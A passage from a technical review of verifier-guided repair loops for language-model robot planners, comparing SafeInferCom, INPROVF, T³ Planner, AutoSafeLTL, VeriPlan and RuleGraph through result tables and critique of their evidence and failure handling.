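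*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) looked only at answers that models wrote down unprompted. It studied eight models, including the 7B model that SafeInferCom uses. Once a model had stated an answer to a mathematics problem, more than 90% of its later reflections confirmed that answer, right or wrong. Models therefore seem to abandon few of the answers they state, while forced extraction finds many answers that they never committed to.

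The verifier makes it possible to stop at the right time. Caldarella and colleagues tried stopping without one, once the answer had stayed the same for a set number of steps, but an unchanged answer may still be wrong. On their image-based tasks, the share of questions on which the model lost a correct answer rose from 10.1% to 14.1% when they required two unchanged steps, and to 18.4% when they required five.

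### How many failures the loops recovered

Xu and colleagues compared SafeInferCom with ordinary re-prompting, in which VAL checks only the finished plan and the model gets up to three rounds. It isn't clear whether the first attempt counts as one of the three. In the combined method, SafeInferCom runs inside each round. The "recovered" columns show the net share of the initial failures that each method turned into successes:

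| Method | 7B: solved | 7B: recovered | 14B: solved | 14B: recovered | 32B: solved | 32B: recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 10.4% | | 54.8% | | 82.8% | |
| Re-prompting | 13.6% | 4% | 83.2% | 63% | 92.6% | 57% |
| Early stopping only | 13.0% | 3% | 60.0% | 12% | 88.6% | 34% |
| SafeInferCom | 14.2% | 4% | 78.2% | 52% | 93.2% | 60% |
| SafeInferCom and re-prompting | 19.6% | 10% | 90.8% | 80% | 98.4% | 91% |

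Re-prompting recovered 142 of the 14B model's 226 failures and 49 of the 32B model's 86, but only 16 of the 7B model's 448. A model apparently has to be fairly good at a task before a description of its error helps much.

The paper does not compare re-prompting with fresh retries, but the success rates in each domain allow a rough estimate. If every problem in a domain had the same chance of success, two fresh retries would recover about 76 failures with the 7B model, 176 with the 14B model and 81 with the 32B model, more than re-prompting recovered in each case. These are overestimates, since difficulty varies within each domain. Still, retries alone could explain the whole gain from re-prompting, and the 7B model might have done better with them.

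The gap between SafeInferCom and early stopping is better evidence that feedback helps, because both check the reasoning at up to 20 transitions. Feedback and replanning raised success by 18 percentage points for the 14B model, nearly 5 for the 32B model and 1 for the 7B model. Some of this gain may come from extra reasoning, since only SafeInferCom stops the model from finishing with a bad plan. The comparison also can't separate the effects of ordinary feedback and the replanning prompt, and Xu and colleagues don't report how often replanning started or worked.

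With SafeInferCom, the average number of checkpoints between an unsafe candidate and a safe one fell from 4.03 to 2.73 for the 7B model, from 3.72 to 2.70 for the 14B model, and from 3.88 to 1.99 for the 32B model. The larger models therefore often corrected the error before the replanning rule could apply.

Checking during reasoning wasn't clearly better than re-prompting after a complete plan. SafeInferCom alone did about as well as three rounds of re-prompting with the 7B and 32B models, and 5 points worse with the 14B model. Combining the two beat re-prompting alone with all three models. Bhat and colleagues found a larger advantage for checking during reasoning when they gave both approaches the same verifiers and up to four attempts. With Qwen3-30B, checking during reasoning solved 97.9% of maze problems, compared with 88.8% when the verifiers checked only the final answer. Their system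 returns "No solution" after five failed corrections within an attempt.

### Tokens and time

The combined method used slightly fewer tokens than re-prompting alone, because it could stop as soon as a valid plan appeared:

| Mean tokens per problem | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2,720 | 2,808 | 1,955 |
| Re-prompting | 4,861 | 4,014 | 2,290 |
| SafeInferCom | 3,953 | 3,220 | 2,337 |
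| SafeInferCom and re-prompting | 4,463 | 3,952 | 2,119 |

With the 32B model, the combined method averaged 116 seconds per problem, compared with 132 for a single attempt and 151 for re-prompting. SafeInferCom alone averaged 130 seconds, but repeated interventions can make it very slow on hard problems. Its slowest 5% of problems took at least 356 seconds, compared with 276 for a single attempt.

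With the 32B model, the combined method used fewer tokens and less time than SafeInferCom alone. This is odd, because the combined method runs SafeInferCom first and adds further rounds only if that fails. The difference may come from chance variation between runs or from different settings. The small reductions with this model are therefore weak evidence that the combined method is more efficient.

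### Household tasks and other models

The same three models did much worse in VirtualHome, the household simulator from the Safety Chip experiments. A program based on the simulator checked whether each action was possible and whether the plan respected the constraints and reached the goal.

| Method | 7B: solved | 7B: tokens | 14B: solved | 14B: tokens | 32B: solved | 32B: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
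| One attempt | 3% | 1,489 | 20% | 1,227 | 34% | 1,282 |
| SafeInferCom | 8% | 7,779 | 59% | 4,411 | 52% | 3,520 |
| SafeInferCom and re-prompting | 16% | 20,746 | 69% | 7,823 | 61% | 7,988 |

The gains are large, but the combined method used more than six times as many tokens as a single attempt with the two larger models, and about 14 times as many with the 7B model. The 14B model also overtook the 32B model once both received feedback. Xu and colleagues tested neither re-prompting alone nor early stopping here, so the source of the gains is uncertain.

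They also tried two small models from other families on the Logistics problems. Qwen3-4B-Thinking solved 64% in one attempt, 67% with SafeInferCom and 97% with the combined method. For Phi-4-mini-reasoning, the figures were 6%, 7% and 19%. For both models, nearly all the improvement came with the extra rounds.

All of these models are small by current standards. The method is hard to apply to the largest models because it has to read the raw reasoning, pause it, copy the state of the computation and insert text. Anyone can do this with an open model on their own hardware, but companies that sell access to larger models usually don't allow it.

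### Why the same error returns

Feedback doesn't always stop a recurring error. Xu and colleagues write that a model may keep making the same mistake until it runs out of tokens, for instance by moving a block before clearing the one above it. They don't say how often this happens. The error message in that example identifies the problem precisely, so the model can't be repeating the mistake for lack of information.

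Seeing the faulty step in the text may be part of the cause. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) gave six small language models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) a record of a failed software tool call and its error message, then measured how likely they were to write that call again. Among four candidate calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it.

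To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, and most of the effect remained. The text of the failed action accounted for 83% of the effect, so the models were mainly copying text already in their context. Telling them not to repeat failed calls made no difference, but replacing the failed call with a short description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect.

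SafeInferCom leaves the faulty reasoning in the context and repeats the failing action in its feedback, so it may encourage the same copying. The effect was weaker in the larger models of each family that Gumaan tested, and his largest model is about a quarter the size of SafeInferCom's smallest. Copying could help explain why the 7B model responded poorly to feedback, but nobody has measured it in these planners. A direct test would remove the faulty steps from the context and leave only a description of the error.

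Larger models also repeat errors, though not necessarily for this reason. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write new trick questions for a psychological test. The models then explained what was wrong with their rejected questions and tried again. In 97 of 120 cases, the second attempt failed in the same way as the first. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), models had ten rounds of feedback on each problem. o4-mini classified the remaining errors and attributed 62.8% to 100% of them, depending on the task and model, to a failure to take in the feedback.

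*Seq@K* gives a more recent example, in which GPT-5.2 answered an off-topic question it should have declined. Its revisions changed parts of the answer the feedback had not criticised, and all five attempts failed on the same point. Gemini 3 Flash, given the same kind of feedback, added the refusal on its third attempt and passed on its fourth.

### A classical planner solves every problem

Xu and colleagues also gave the 500 problems to Fast Downward, a classical planner that searches through possible actions without a language model. It solved all of them, which confirms that every task was feasible and that any failure was due to the language model. The best language-model method left 8 problems unsolved with the 32B model, 46 with the 14B model and 402 with the 7B model.

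Xu and colleagues give several reasons for still using a language model. A classical planner needs a rigid symbolic description of the task and a carefully built model of every action, while a language model can interpret loosely worded instructions and produce a plan directly. The classical planner's search can also require a great deal of computation as the number of objects and the length of the plan grow. And an environment such as VirtualHome may have a program for checking plans but no ready-made planner.

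The first reason doesn't apply to their main experiment. VAL needs the same description of the actions and the goal as Fast Downward, so using a language model saved no modelling work. The same is true of their demonstration with a block-stacking robot arm, in which a vision model turned a camera image into a symbolic description of the blocks and SafeInferCom planned from it. Fast Downward could presumably have planned from that description too. Xu and colleagues suggest extending the system to plain-language tasks by translating them into formal specifications, as Safety Chip does, but a mistranslation would then weaken the guarantee.

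Results from a much stronger model give some support to the argument about scale. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* used 360 harder problems from eight domains, of which Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 and the best classical planner solved 234. In Miconic, however, the classical planners solved all 45 problems and Gemini solved 36. The classical planners ran on a single processor core and typically needed only seconds for the problems they solved, while the language models required large clusters of graphics processors.

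VirtualHome is the strongest case for the language model, because using a planner there would mean building one first. That may be less work than it sounds, since a checker that can simulate the effect of each action already contains most of what a search needs, although searching through a house full of objects could be slow. The language model's best result in VirtualHome was 69%, so even there about three in ten tasks ended without a valid plan.

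## Repairing controllers, trajectories and specifications

In the loops described so far, the model repairs a list of actions using a counterexample, a trace that shows where the list goes wrong. Three systems from 2025 use the same loop to repair something else. INPROVF repairs a controller, which determines how a robot reacts to events it can't predict. T³ Planner repairs a trajectory, which has positions and times. AutoSafeLTL repairs the LTL formula that describes the task.

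### When the environment can always block the robot

In *INPROVF* (Meng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the robot's controller comes from formal synthesis, which builds a controller directly from a specification. The specification has the form

φₑ → φₛ

where φₑ contains assumptions about the environment and φₛ contains what the robot guarantees if they hold. Goals have the form `G F goal`, meaning that the goal must come true again and again. This restricted kind of LTL is called GR(1), and synthesis takes much less computation for it than for full LTL.

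The synthesis software treats the problem as a game. In each turn, the environment changes in any way the assumptions allow, and then the robot responds. If the robot has a strategy that always meets the guarantees, the specification is realisable, and the software turns that strategy into the controller. If not, the specification is unrealisable, and the environment has a counterstrategy, a way of choosing its moves so that the robot fails however it responds.

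A specification can be unrealisable without being contradictory. *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* (Alur, Moarref and Topcu, 2013) deals with specifications that some traces satisfy but that no system can guarantee.

Suppose the lab has a left door and a right door, and a trolley always blocks one of them. The robot can wait at a door, walk to the other one, or enter through the door in front of it if that door is free. Its goal is `G F in_lab`, which it can meet by getting in and staying there. The original specification assumes that the trolley never moves, so the controller just walks to the free door. Then somebody moves the trolley. Once the specification allows the trolley to move every turn, the environment has this counterstrategy:

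| Robot is at | Trolley moves to | Robot can | Robot is then at |
|---|---|---|---|
| left door | left door | wait or walk across | left or right door |
| right door | right door | wait or walk across | right or left door |

The robot never gets in. It would if the trolley happened to stay at the other door, so some traces satisfy the specification, but the robot can't bring them about.

The specification becomes realisable if the robot gains a skill that takes it from the left door through the right door in a single turn, without stopping outside. If the robot starts at the right door, it can first walk to the left one. From there, it uses the new skill when the trolley blocks the left door, and enters on the left when the trolley blocks the right door. The environment no longer has a counterstrategy. This relies on the trolley not moving while the robot carries out the skill. If the real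 trolley can move that fast, the check will approve a repair that doesn't work.

Besides adding skills, Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, list revising the specification and adding assumptions. Alur, Moarref and Topcu's algorithm uses the counterstrategy to propose missing assumptions, and *Robot-Initiated Specification Repair through Grounded Language Interaction* (2017) applies their method to a robot that takes instructions in plain language. In the example, the new assumption might be that the trolley stays still while the robot walks. This would make the specification realisable, but someone could still move the trolley.

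### INPROVF: turning a counterstrategy into feedback

*INPROVF* uses as its main example a robot that carries a cup between two tables in a factory. The specification assumes that the cup can only become full or empty while it is on a table, and it forbids an empty cup in region x0. The robot is in x2, on its way from x4 to x0, when the cup in its gripper becomes empty, so it may not go on to x0. It has a skill for driving back to x4, but that skill has to start in x0. The repair is a new skill that takes the robot from x2 through x1 to x4, where it can put the cup down and wait for a refill.

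To find such a skill, the system gives a language model the existing skills, the task, the violated assumption and an English description of how the controller normally behaves. The model proposes one or more new skills, each with a starting state, possible intermediate states and an end state. A program adds these skills to the specification, relaxes the violated assumption and checks whether the result is realisable.

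Meng and colleagues don't send the counterstrategy itself to the model, because they doubt that the model could use its formal notation. Other programs extract short messages from it:

| Type of feedback | What the program looks for | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | a skill that breaks the required format | the faulty part and the format rule |
| Safety | a point in the counterstrategy after which the robot has no permitted move | the skill and the safety rule it breaks |
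| Liveness | a group of states that the robot can't leave and where some goal never comes true | the goals it can't reach |

A skill might have a syntax error because its starting state includes something the robot can't control, such as the position of an obstacle. In the cup example, one candidate skill broke the rule against the robot and a cone being in x3 at the same time, and the safety feedback identified both the skill and the rule. For another candidate, the liveness feedback was that the robot could not satisfy the goal of having the cup on its loading table when empty.

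The safety message leads almost directly to the cause, since the fault is in the skill it identifies. The liveness message is less direct. The two rows of the trolley table form a group of states that the robot can't leave, so the feedback would state that the robot can't reach `in_lab` but not that the trolley can always get to the door first.

Meng and colleagues tested 12 violations in four settings: the factory, a larger factory, an apartment where a robot does laundry, and an emergency room that a swarm of robots patrols. They used o1-preview, a reasoning model from September 2024, with a limit of five feedback rounds and three runs for each violation:

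| Version | Repaired |
|---|---|
| INPROVF | 35 of 36 (97%) |
| No feedback from the formal analysis | 26 of 36 (72%) |
| No English descriptions of the environment and controller | 20 of 36 (56%) |

Feedback raised the success rate by 25 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 16 points, or more because the 36 runs cover only 12 violations. It isn't clear whether the version without feedback showed the model its rejected skills, so it may have tested either bare rejections or fresh retries. Leaving out the English descriptions lowered the success rate more than leaving out feedback did, which suggests the first prompt mattered at least as much as the repairs.

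The model's main advantage was speed on large problems. An earlier method by the same group, which searches for new skills without a language model, took 144 seconds on average in the small factory, compared with 92 for INPROVF. It never finished within 3,000 seconds in the three larger settings. When the researchers ran it on one violation without a time limit, it ran out of memory after more than five hours.

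INPROVF's times exclude the time the language model spends writing the English descriptions, which it does once per setting, before anything goes wrong. In the small factory this took another 82 seconds, and including it would make a single repair slower than with the old method. The old method also ran unoptimised code on CPUs, while the language model ran on GPUs.

### Signal temporal logic

T³ Planner checks trajectories against signal temporal logic (STL), the extension of LTL that Dai and colleagues used for their missions. Basic statements in STL compare a measured quantity with a threshold, and its temporal operators have time intervals. `F_[0,30] φ` means that φ holds at some moment in the first 30 seconds, and `G_[0,30] φ` means that φ holds throughout those 30 seconds.

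An STL formula also has a robustness score, which is positive if the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative if the trajectory violates it. As Tumova and colleagues define it, the score of a basic statement is its distance from the threshold. "Eventually" takes the highest score in the interval, "always" takes the lowest, and "and" takes the lower of its two parts.

Suppose the lab robot must get within 1 metre of the bench in 30 seconds and stay at least 0.5 metres from a technician during that time. With b and p as the distances to the bench and the technician, the formula is

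`F_[0,30](1 − b ≥ 0) ∧ G_[0,30](p − 0.5 ≥ 0)`

| Time | b | p | 1 − b | p − 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 9.0 m | 4.0 m | −8.0 | 3.5 |
| 10 s | 6.0 m | 1.5 m | −5.0 | 1.0 |
| 20 s | 4.0 m | 0.7 m | −3.0 | 0.2 |
| 30 s | 2.0 m | 2.0 m | −1.0 | 1.5 |
| 40 s | 0.5 m | 3.0 m | 0.5 | 2.5 |

On these samples alone, the first half of the formula scores −1.0 and the second 0.2, so the whole formula scores −1.0. The robot reaches the bench, but too late. The overall score doesn't show that lateness is the problem, or even which half failed. A verifier would have to report the two halves' scores separately, which is easy because it already computes both.

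### T³ Planner: three levels and a failed output

Li and Zhao (2025), in *T³ Planner*, divide motion planning into three levels, each with its own check:

| Level | What the model writes | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Task planner | a sequence of points to visit | the STL formula without its time limits |
| Time planner | an arrival time for each point | the full STL formula |
| Trajectory planner | a Python program that steers the robot | syntax, then the full formula on simulated trajectories |

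An output fails if its robustness score is negative. The model then receives the failed output and a request to reflect on the error and try again. Li and Zhao don't describe sending it the score, the time of the violation or the part of the formula that failed. The feedback is therefore little more than a rejection, although the task planner has the formula in its prompt and could check its own output. The paper's formula for the trajectory planner doesn't include the failed output, so that planner may start again from scratch.

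The check that fails suggests which level is at fault, but the cause may lie in an earlier level. Suppose a robot with a top speed of 1 m/s has to visit three rooms in 30 seconds, and the task planner chooses an order that requires a 40-metre route when another order needs only 25 metres. The first check ignores time and accepts the order. The time planner can then assign three arrival times within 30 seconds, which also pass because the formula does not limit speed. The plan fails only when a simulated robot tries to follow the schedule, so the trajectory planner is flagged even though the order of the rooms caused the failure.

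Whether the loop can recover depends on where it restarts, which the paper describes in two different ways. In the overview, a failed trajectory sends the process back to the task planner, which could choose a better order. In the detailed description, only the trajectory planner writes a new program, and no program can make the robot cover 40 metres in time. The two descriptions also differ on whether a timing failure leads to a new task plan or only to new arrival times.

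Li and Zhao tested three scenarios: visiting rooms in a household, collecting keys that open doors ("Chip"), and driving a robot that must recharge before going to its destinations. In the baseline, AutoTAMP, a language model translates the instruction into signal temporal logic (STL) and a conventional planner finds the trajectory.

| Success rate | Household | Chip | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
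| AutoTAMP with GPT-4o | 56.7% | 61.3% | 50.0% |
| T³ Planner with GPT-4o | 91.7% | 91.6% | 83.7% |
| T³ Planner with DeepSeek-reasoner | 95.1% | 97.7% | 93.7% |
| T³ Planner with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.7% | 98.1% | 97.0% |
| T³ Planner with fine-tuned Qwen3-4B | 92.5% | 97.2% | 92.3% |

Most of AutoTAMP's failures came from mistranslated instructions, whereas T³ Planner used formulas that human annotators had checked. So much of the gap between the two may come from better formulas rather than from repair. Removing the formula from GPT-4o's task-planning prompt reduced success in the Chip scenario from 96% to 22% but made little difference in the other two scenarios.

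Li and Zhao don't state a round limit or report success rates without the repair loop, so it is unknown how much repair contributes. Its contribution is probably modest for the first two levels, where they describe high success rates on the first attempt. The trajectory planner succeeded in all ten trials, averaging 2.2 model calls per trial at about 18 seconds each.

On 20 harder instructions that combined several constraints, GPT-4o succeeded on only 60% and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 85%. In one example that allowed the robot to visit each room only once, two models routed it through the living room a second time on the way to another room. A check of only the planned points could miss this. RoboGuard missed a similar violation when a plan gave the destination but not the regions on the way.

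A newer system, *STeP* (2026), has a model split the instruction into subtasks with an STL formula for each. It uses these formulas to monitor execution and replan, so a negative score at least shows which subtask has failed.

### AutoSafeLTL: does the formula permit anything unsafe?

The checks in T³ Planner assume that the formula is right. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model*, check the formula itself. Their system, AutoSafeLTL, translates driving instructions into LTL and compares the result with a set of safety rules. The test is language inclusion:

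L(φ) ⊆ L(ψ)

Here L(φ) is the set of traces that satisfy the task formula φ, and L(ψ) is the set of those that satisfy the safety rule ψ. The task formula passes if every trace that satisfies it also satisfies the safety rule. A counterexample is a trace that satisfies φ but violates ψ.

This test is strict because a correct translation will nearly always fail it unless the instruction includes the safety rule. For example, `F in_lab` correctly translates "go to the lab", but it fails against the rule `¬in_lab U sanitised` because it also permits traces in which the robot enters the lab unsanitised.

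All the first formulas from GPT-4, LLaMA and nl2spec, an existing translation tool, failed on the 300 test tasks. So did 98% of those from AutoSafeLTL's fine-tuned model, even though 281 of its 300 translations were accurate. The initial violation rate therefore mostly measures whether the formula repeats the safety rules, rather than whether the model misunderstood the task.

After a failure, AutoSafeLTL extracts the counterexample and the path it takes through the automata. GPT-4 explains the violation and suggests a change, and a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters rewrites the formula. Before the inclusion test, GPT-4 also replaces propositions with their closest matches in the safety rules, so that `go_straight_500m` and `straight_500m` are treated as the same proposition.

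| Version | Violations in the output | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA with the checks | 0% | 16.2 |
| GPT-4 with the checks | 0% | 7.8 |
| nl2spec with the checks | 0% | 6.5 |
| AutoSafeLTL | 0% | 4.3 |
| AutoSafeLTL without matching propositions | 0% | 15.0 |
| AutoSafeLTL without GPT-4's explanation | 0% | 11.0 |

The 0% follows from the design, like Safety Chip's 100% safety rate, because the system never outputs a formula that fails the test. The system has a round limit and a timeout, but Li and colleagues don't state their values or how many tasks ended without a formula. It is also unclear whether the averages include those tasks. (The paper's text gives AutoSafeLTL's average as 5.7 in one place.) Each round took about 0.8 seconds for a single task, so 4.3 rounds would take a little over three seconds.

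Joining the task and the rule with "and" is a much simpler repair that always passes the test. The formula `F in_lab ∧ (¬in_lab U sanitised)` permits only traces that obey the rule, and it keeps the whole task. A program can write it without a counterexample or a language model. This approach fails when the task and the rule conflict, as `F in_lab` and `G ¬in_lab` do. No trace satisfies both, so the joined formula permits nothing and still passes the inclusion test. The checks that Li and colleagues describe don't screen for this. A language model is more useful in these cases because it may find another way to do what the user wanted.

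### A repaired formula that loses the task

Li and colleagues put safety ahead of fidelity to the instruction, and their main example shows what that can cost. The user asks the car to go straight for 200 metres, turn right onto Maple Street, drive 500 metres, turn left onto Oak Street and arrive after another 300 metres. The first formula includes `F straight_200m`, so the car has to drive the first stretch. After three rounds, this part has become

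`G(location_start → (F str_200m ∨ G ¬str_200m))`

The expression in the inner brackets means that the car either drives 200 metres at some point or never does. Every possible trace satisfies this, so the new version requires nothing. The part about the turns applies only if the car turns right onto Maple Street. The only other requirement is that the destination is on the left on Maple Street at the second step. If that proposition is true, a car that stays parked satisfies the repaired formula.

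The repaired formula, as printed, also doesn't seem to pass the system's own safety test. One part of the safety rule is `G(straight_1km → arrive_destination)`. The repaired formula mentions neither proposition, so it permits a trace where `straight_1km` is true while `arrive_destination` is false. The software may have matched these propositions to others with different names, or the paper may have printed the wrong formula.

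To measure fidelity, Li and colleagues checked on 1,000 tasks whether the formula preserved elements such as waypoints and actions. The score fell from 94.7% after the first stage of fine-tuning to 91.1% after the last, which trained the model to repair safety violations. If the metric mainly checks that waypoints are present, the formula in the example above could pass, because it still contains the first 200 metres but no longer requires them. A better test would be another inclusion test, with the user's goal in place of the safety rule, that searches for a trace satisfying the repaired formula without completing the task.

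### How close each counterexample comes to the cause

INPROVF's safety feedback is the most direct of the three because it identifies the faulty skill and the rule it breaks. The liveness feedback from INPROVF gives only the goal that the robot can't reach, and a failed output from T³ Planner shows only that something went wrong at that level or an earlier one.

AutoSafeLTL's counterexample is harder to classify. It is an exact example of what the formula wrongly permits, and the cause is usually a missing rule. In the driving example, though, the reported counterexample was `!straight_200m`, a trace without the first stretch of road. It doesn't show which rule is missing, and the model responded by rewriting the clause about that stretch. Adding GPT-4's explanations reduced the average number of rounds from 11.0 to 4.3, so they apparently helped the smaller model find changes that passed.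 However, a formula passes if it excludes unsafe traces, even if it no longer preserves the task.

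## What the robot does when repair fails

Some loops end without an accepted plan however good the feedback is. The system then has to try something else, change the task, ask somebody or give up, and the right choice depends on why the loop stopped:

| Why the loop stops | What this establishes | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|
| The budget runs out | the model found no accepted plan in that many attempts | a search, or fresh retries |
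| The same violation keeps returning | the feedback isn't leading to a repair | a fresh start without the old plans |
| The model declares the task impossible | nothing without a check | a search |
| A search proves the task infeasible | no plan satisfies the rules in the given world model | a change to the goal, the rules or the situation |

Only the search proves that the task is infeasible. Exhausting the repair budget can be weak evidence of that. For example, if 10 of 100 tasks are infeasible and the loop solves 81 of the 90 feasible ones, it fails on 19 tasks, 9 of which are feasible.

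A returning violation is also ambiguous. In the original lab example, the model can alternate between two violations although a valid plan exists. If the robot starts with the sample in its gripper and can't put it down, the model will produce the same alternation, but now there is no valid plan to find. (To catch alternation, a program should compare each violation with those from all earlier rounds.)

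The model's own judgment is no more reliable. GPT-4 classified a solvable Mystery Blocksworld problem as impossible, and VIRF's TASK_ABORT also ends the loop based on an unchecked claim.

### Proving that no plan exists

Suppose the lab robot is in storage, unsanitised and already holding the sample. It has no action for putting the sample down, but it can drive to its charging dock. A program can settle whether the delivery is possible by searching the same kind of pairs as in the discussion of Safety Chip, this time forwards from the start:

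1. Put the starting pair on a list.
2. Take a pair from the list and try every action from it. Discard actions that are impossible or break a rule.
3. Add each new pair that results to the list.
4. Stop when the list contains a finished pair, or when there are no untried pairs left.

In this example the list never grows beyond two pairs. In both pairs, the robot is unsanitised and holding the sample, the automaton for the lab rule is in the "waiting" state, and the gripper rule is unbroken.

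| Action | From storage | From the dock |
|---|---|---|
| go to storage | no change | leads to storage |
| go to the dock | leads to the dock | no change |
| pick up the sample | impossible, gripper full | impossible, gripper full |
| enter the lab | breaks the lab rule | breaks the lab rule |
| sanitise | breaks the gripper rule | breaks the gripper rule |
| deliver | impossible outside the lab | impossible outside the lab |

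Every permitted action leads from one of these pairs to the other or back to the same one. A plan of any length that breaks no rule must therefore end in one of the two, and the robot has not delivered the sample in either. This proves that the task is infeasible. A CEGIS solver that runs out of candidates has not proved this if its plans have a maximum length, because a longer plan might still work.

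The search can also identify what stands in the way. The program changes one thing at a time and searches again:

| Change | Plan that the search finds |
|---|---|
| drop the lab rule | enter the lab, deliver |
| drop the gripper rule | sanitise, enter the lab, deliver |
| give the robot a put-down action | put down, sanitise, pick up, enter the lab, deliver |
| have a person put the sample back on the shelf | sanitise, pick up, enter the lab, deliver |

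Only the last two answers are useful, because dropping the gripper rule would spoil the sample and dropping the lab rule would contaminate the lab.

Like a verifier's acceptance, the proof holds only within the world model. Xu and colleagues state the same limit for the valid plans in SafeInferCom. If an engineer forgot to list the put-down action, a proof that is correct for the model is wrong about the robot. When the environment can interfere, searching for one successful run isn't enough, and the proof must be a counterstrategy.

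A search that runs out of time or memory proves nothing. Its result belongs with the exhausted budget.

### Asking the user to relax a rule

When repair fails, a system can ask the user to change the rules. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) does this, though it helps people plan everyday tasks and doesn't control a robot. GPT-4 translates the user's English rules into LTL and writes the plan. The user confirms an English version of each translation, and a model checker tests the plan. If the plan still fails after three attempts, VeriPlan prompts the user to change the rules or their strictness.

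The user sets each rule's strictness with a slider. A plan that breaks a rule set to 100% is invalid. Below 100%, the rule is a preference, and a plan that breaks it can still pass with a notice to the user. The lower the setting, the less likely the model checker is to test the rule.

In the paper's main example, a family counsellor has to escort three people, P2, P3 and P4, from a waiting room to a counselling room. Hospital rules allow her to escort only one at a time, and P3 must never be alone with P2 or with P4. After a few failed attempts, the user lowers one rule to 50%, thinking that the counsellor might take P2 and P4 together.

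But the original task is feasible. It has the same structure as the puzzle of the wolf, the goat and the cabbage, with P3 as the goat. The counsellor takes P3, comes back alone, takes P2, brings P3 back, takes P4, comes back alone and takes P3 again. Four people in two rooms give 16 states, and 10 of those keep the incompatible pairs apart or supervised, so a search would find this solution at once. The user took the exhausted budget as a sign that the rules were too strict and relaxed a hospital safety rule unnecessarily. A system should search for a solution before it asks anyone to relax a rule, at least when the problem is this small.

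Lee and colleagues tested VeriPlan with 12 people, who each worked on two of three scenarios: the hospital task, cooking for a dinner party and planning a busy week. Participants handled rules that the planner couldn't satisfy in several ways:

- Some negotiated. One participant kept two rules at 100% for patient safety and set the rule against travelling without the counsellor to 70%.
- Six used the sliders to steer the planner. They raised the strictness of rules that GPT-4 kept breaking and lowered it for rules that GPT-4 already followed.
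- Five found new solutions in the feedback on failed plans. One hadn't realised that the counsellor could bring somebody back to the waiting room.
- Five gave up after at most two attempts when they used a version without the rule translator, because the system had misunderstood their rules and they couldn't correct it.

Lowering a rule's percentage because the planner already obeys it is risky in a robot. The user may only want to direct the planner's attention elsewhere, but the model checker will then test that rule less often. Four participants said they didn't know what a given percentage would do.

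Ten of the 12 participants wanted VeriPlan to suggest specific changes, and one asked for a warning about rules that are too important to relax. The repeated search in the lab example could produce such suggestions, and the people who wrote the safety rules could mark which of them users aren't allowed to change. The study measured how useful and satisfying people found the system, but not how many of their final plans were valid or whether the rules they relaxed had been preventing a valid plan.

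### Revising the goal

The other option is to keep the rules and change the goal. RuleGraph, a system described in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban et al., 2026), does this without asking the user. It is designed for instructions that mix harmless requests with dangerous ones, such as an instruction to put an oven mitt on the counter and leave the oven on with its door open.

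RuleGraph splits the instruction into parts and has a language model label each one legitimate or illegitimate. It then derives a safe goal from the legitimate parts, in this case just having the mitt on the counter. If there is no safe goal, it refuses the instruction.

RuleGraph plans in a graph where each relevant safety rule has its own node. Each node produces a plan for the whole goal that obeys its one rule. The system then merges nodes in pairs, and each merged node must produce a plan that obeys the rules of both, until a single node covers every rule. With four rules there are 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 nodes. Each node can make seven attempts, so one goal can take up to 49 plans. A simulator checks whether the actions are possible, but a language model judges whether the plan obeys the rules, which are in plain English. Unlike a sound verifier, RuleGraph can therefore accept a plan that breaks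 a rule.

If any node uses up its attempts, the whole graph stops. The model that wrote the goal receives the feedback from the failed attempts and writes a new goal. RuleGraph commits to no plan if the new goal is infeasible, fails a safety check, or matches the rejected one. Otherwise it rebuilds the graph and starts again.

Requiring the goal to change stops the model from repeating the same goal endlessly, but it could still alternate between two goals, since the paper describes comparing a new goal only with the one that just failed. Keeping a list of all rejected goals, or limiting the number of revisions, would fix this. For the feasibility check, the model is prompted to work out step by step how the robot could reach each part of the goal, and to leave out any part for which it can't. So RuleGraph labels a goal infeasible when the model fails to find a plan, though a search might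 still find one.

Taheri and colleagues compared RuleGraph with RoboGuard, SafePlan (which screens the instruction before planning) and a loop that revises a single plan. All four used GPT-4o. One test set had 70 purely harmful instructions, which the robot should refuse. The other had 97 longer instructions, most of which mixed harmful and legitimate parts. In the table, "Harmful" is the share of instructions whose final plan included the harmful outcome. "Correct" is the share handled properly, either by refusing a purely harmful instruction or by completing all the legitimate parts and nothing else.

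| System | Pure attacks: harmful | Pure attacks: correct | Mixed: harmful | Mixed: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98.6% | 1.4% | 100% | 0% |
| Single-plan loop | 4.3% | 87.1% | 14.4% | 18.6% |
| RoboGuard | 5.7% | 82.9% | 9.3% | 16.5% |
| SafePlan | 2.9% | 94.3% | 5.2% | 19.6% |
| RuleGraph | 0% | 98.6% | 0% | 83.5% |

RuleGraph also completed all 40 harmless instructions, so it didn't reach 0% by refusing everything. But zero harmful plans in 97 is compatible with a true rate of about 3%. The large gap on the mixed instructions is partly due to how the test defines failure. The other systems accept or reject an instruction as a whole, and the test counts a full refusal as a failure when part of the instruction was legitimate.

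The results provide little evidence about goal revision after a failure, because in most of these tasks RuleGraph can remove the dangerous part before it starts planning. Taheri and colleagues don't report how often a node ran out of attempts or what happened to the revised goals, and they didn't test a version without revision. When they replaced the graph with one node for all the rules, correct outcomes on the mixed set fell to 67.0% and harmful ones rose to 2.1%. That version also had far fewer attempts, so the change in structure may not be the only reason for the worse results.

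### When a revised goal still serves the user

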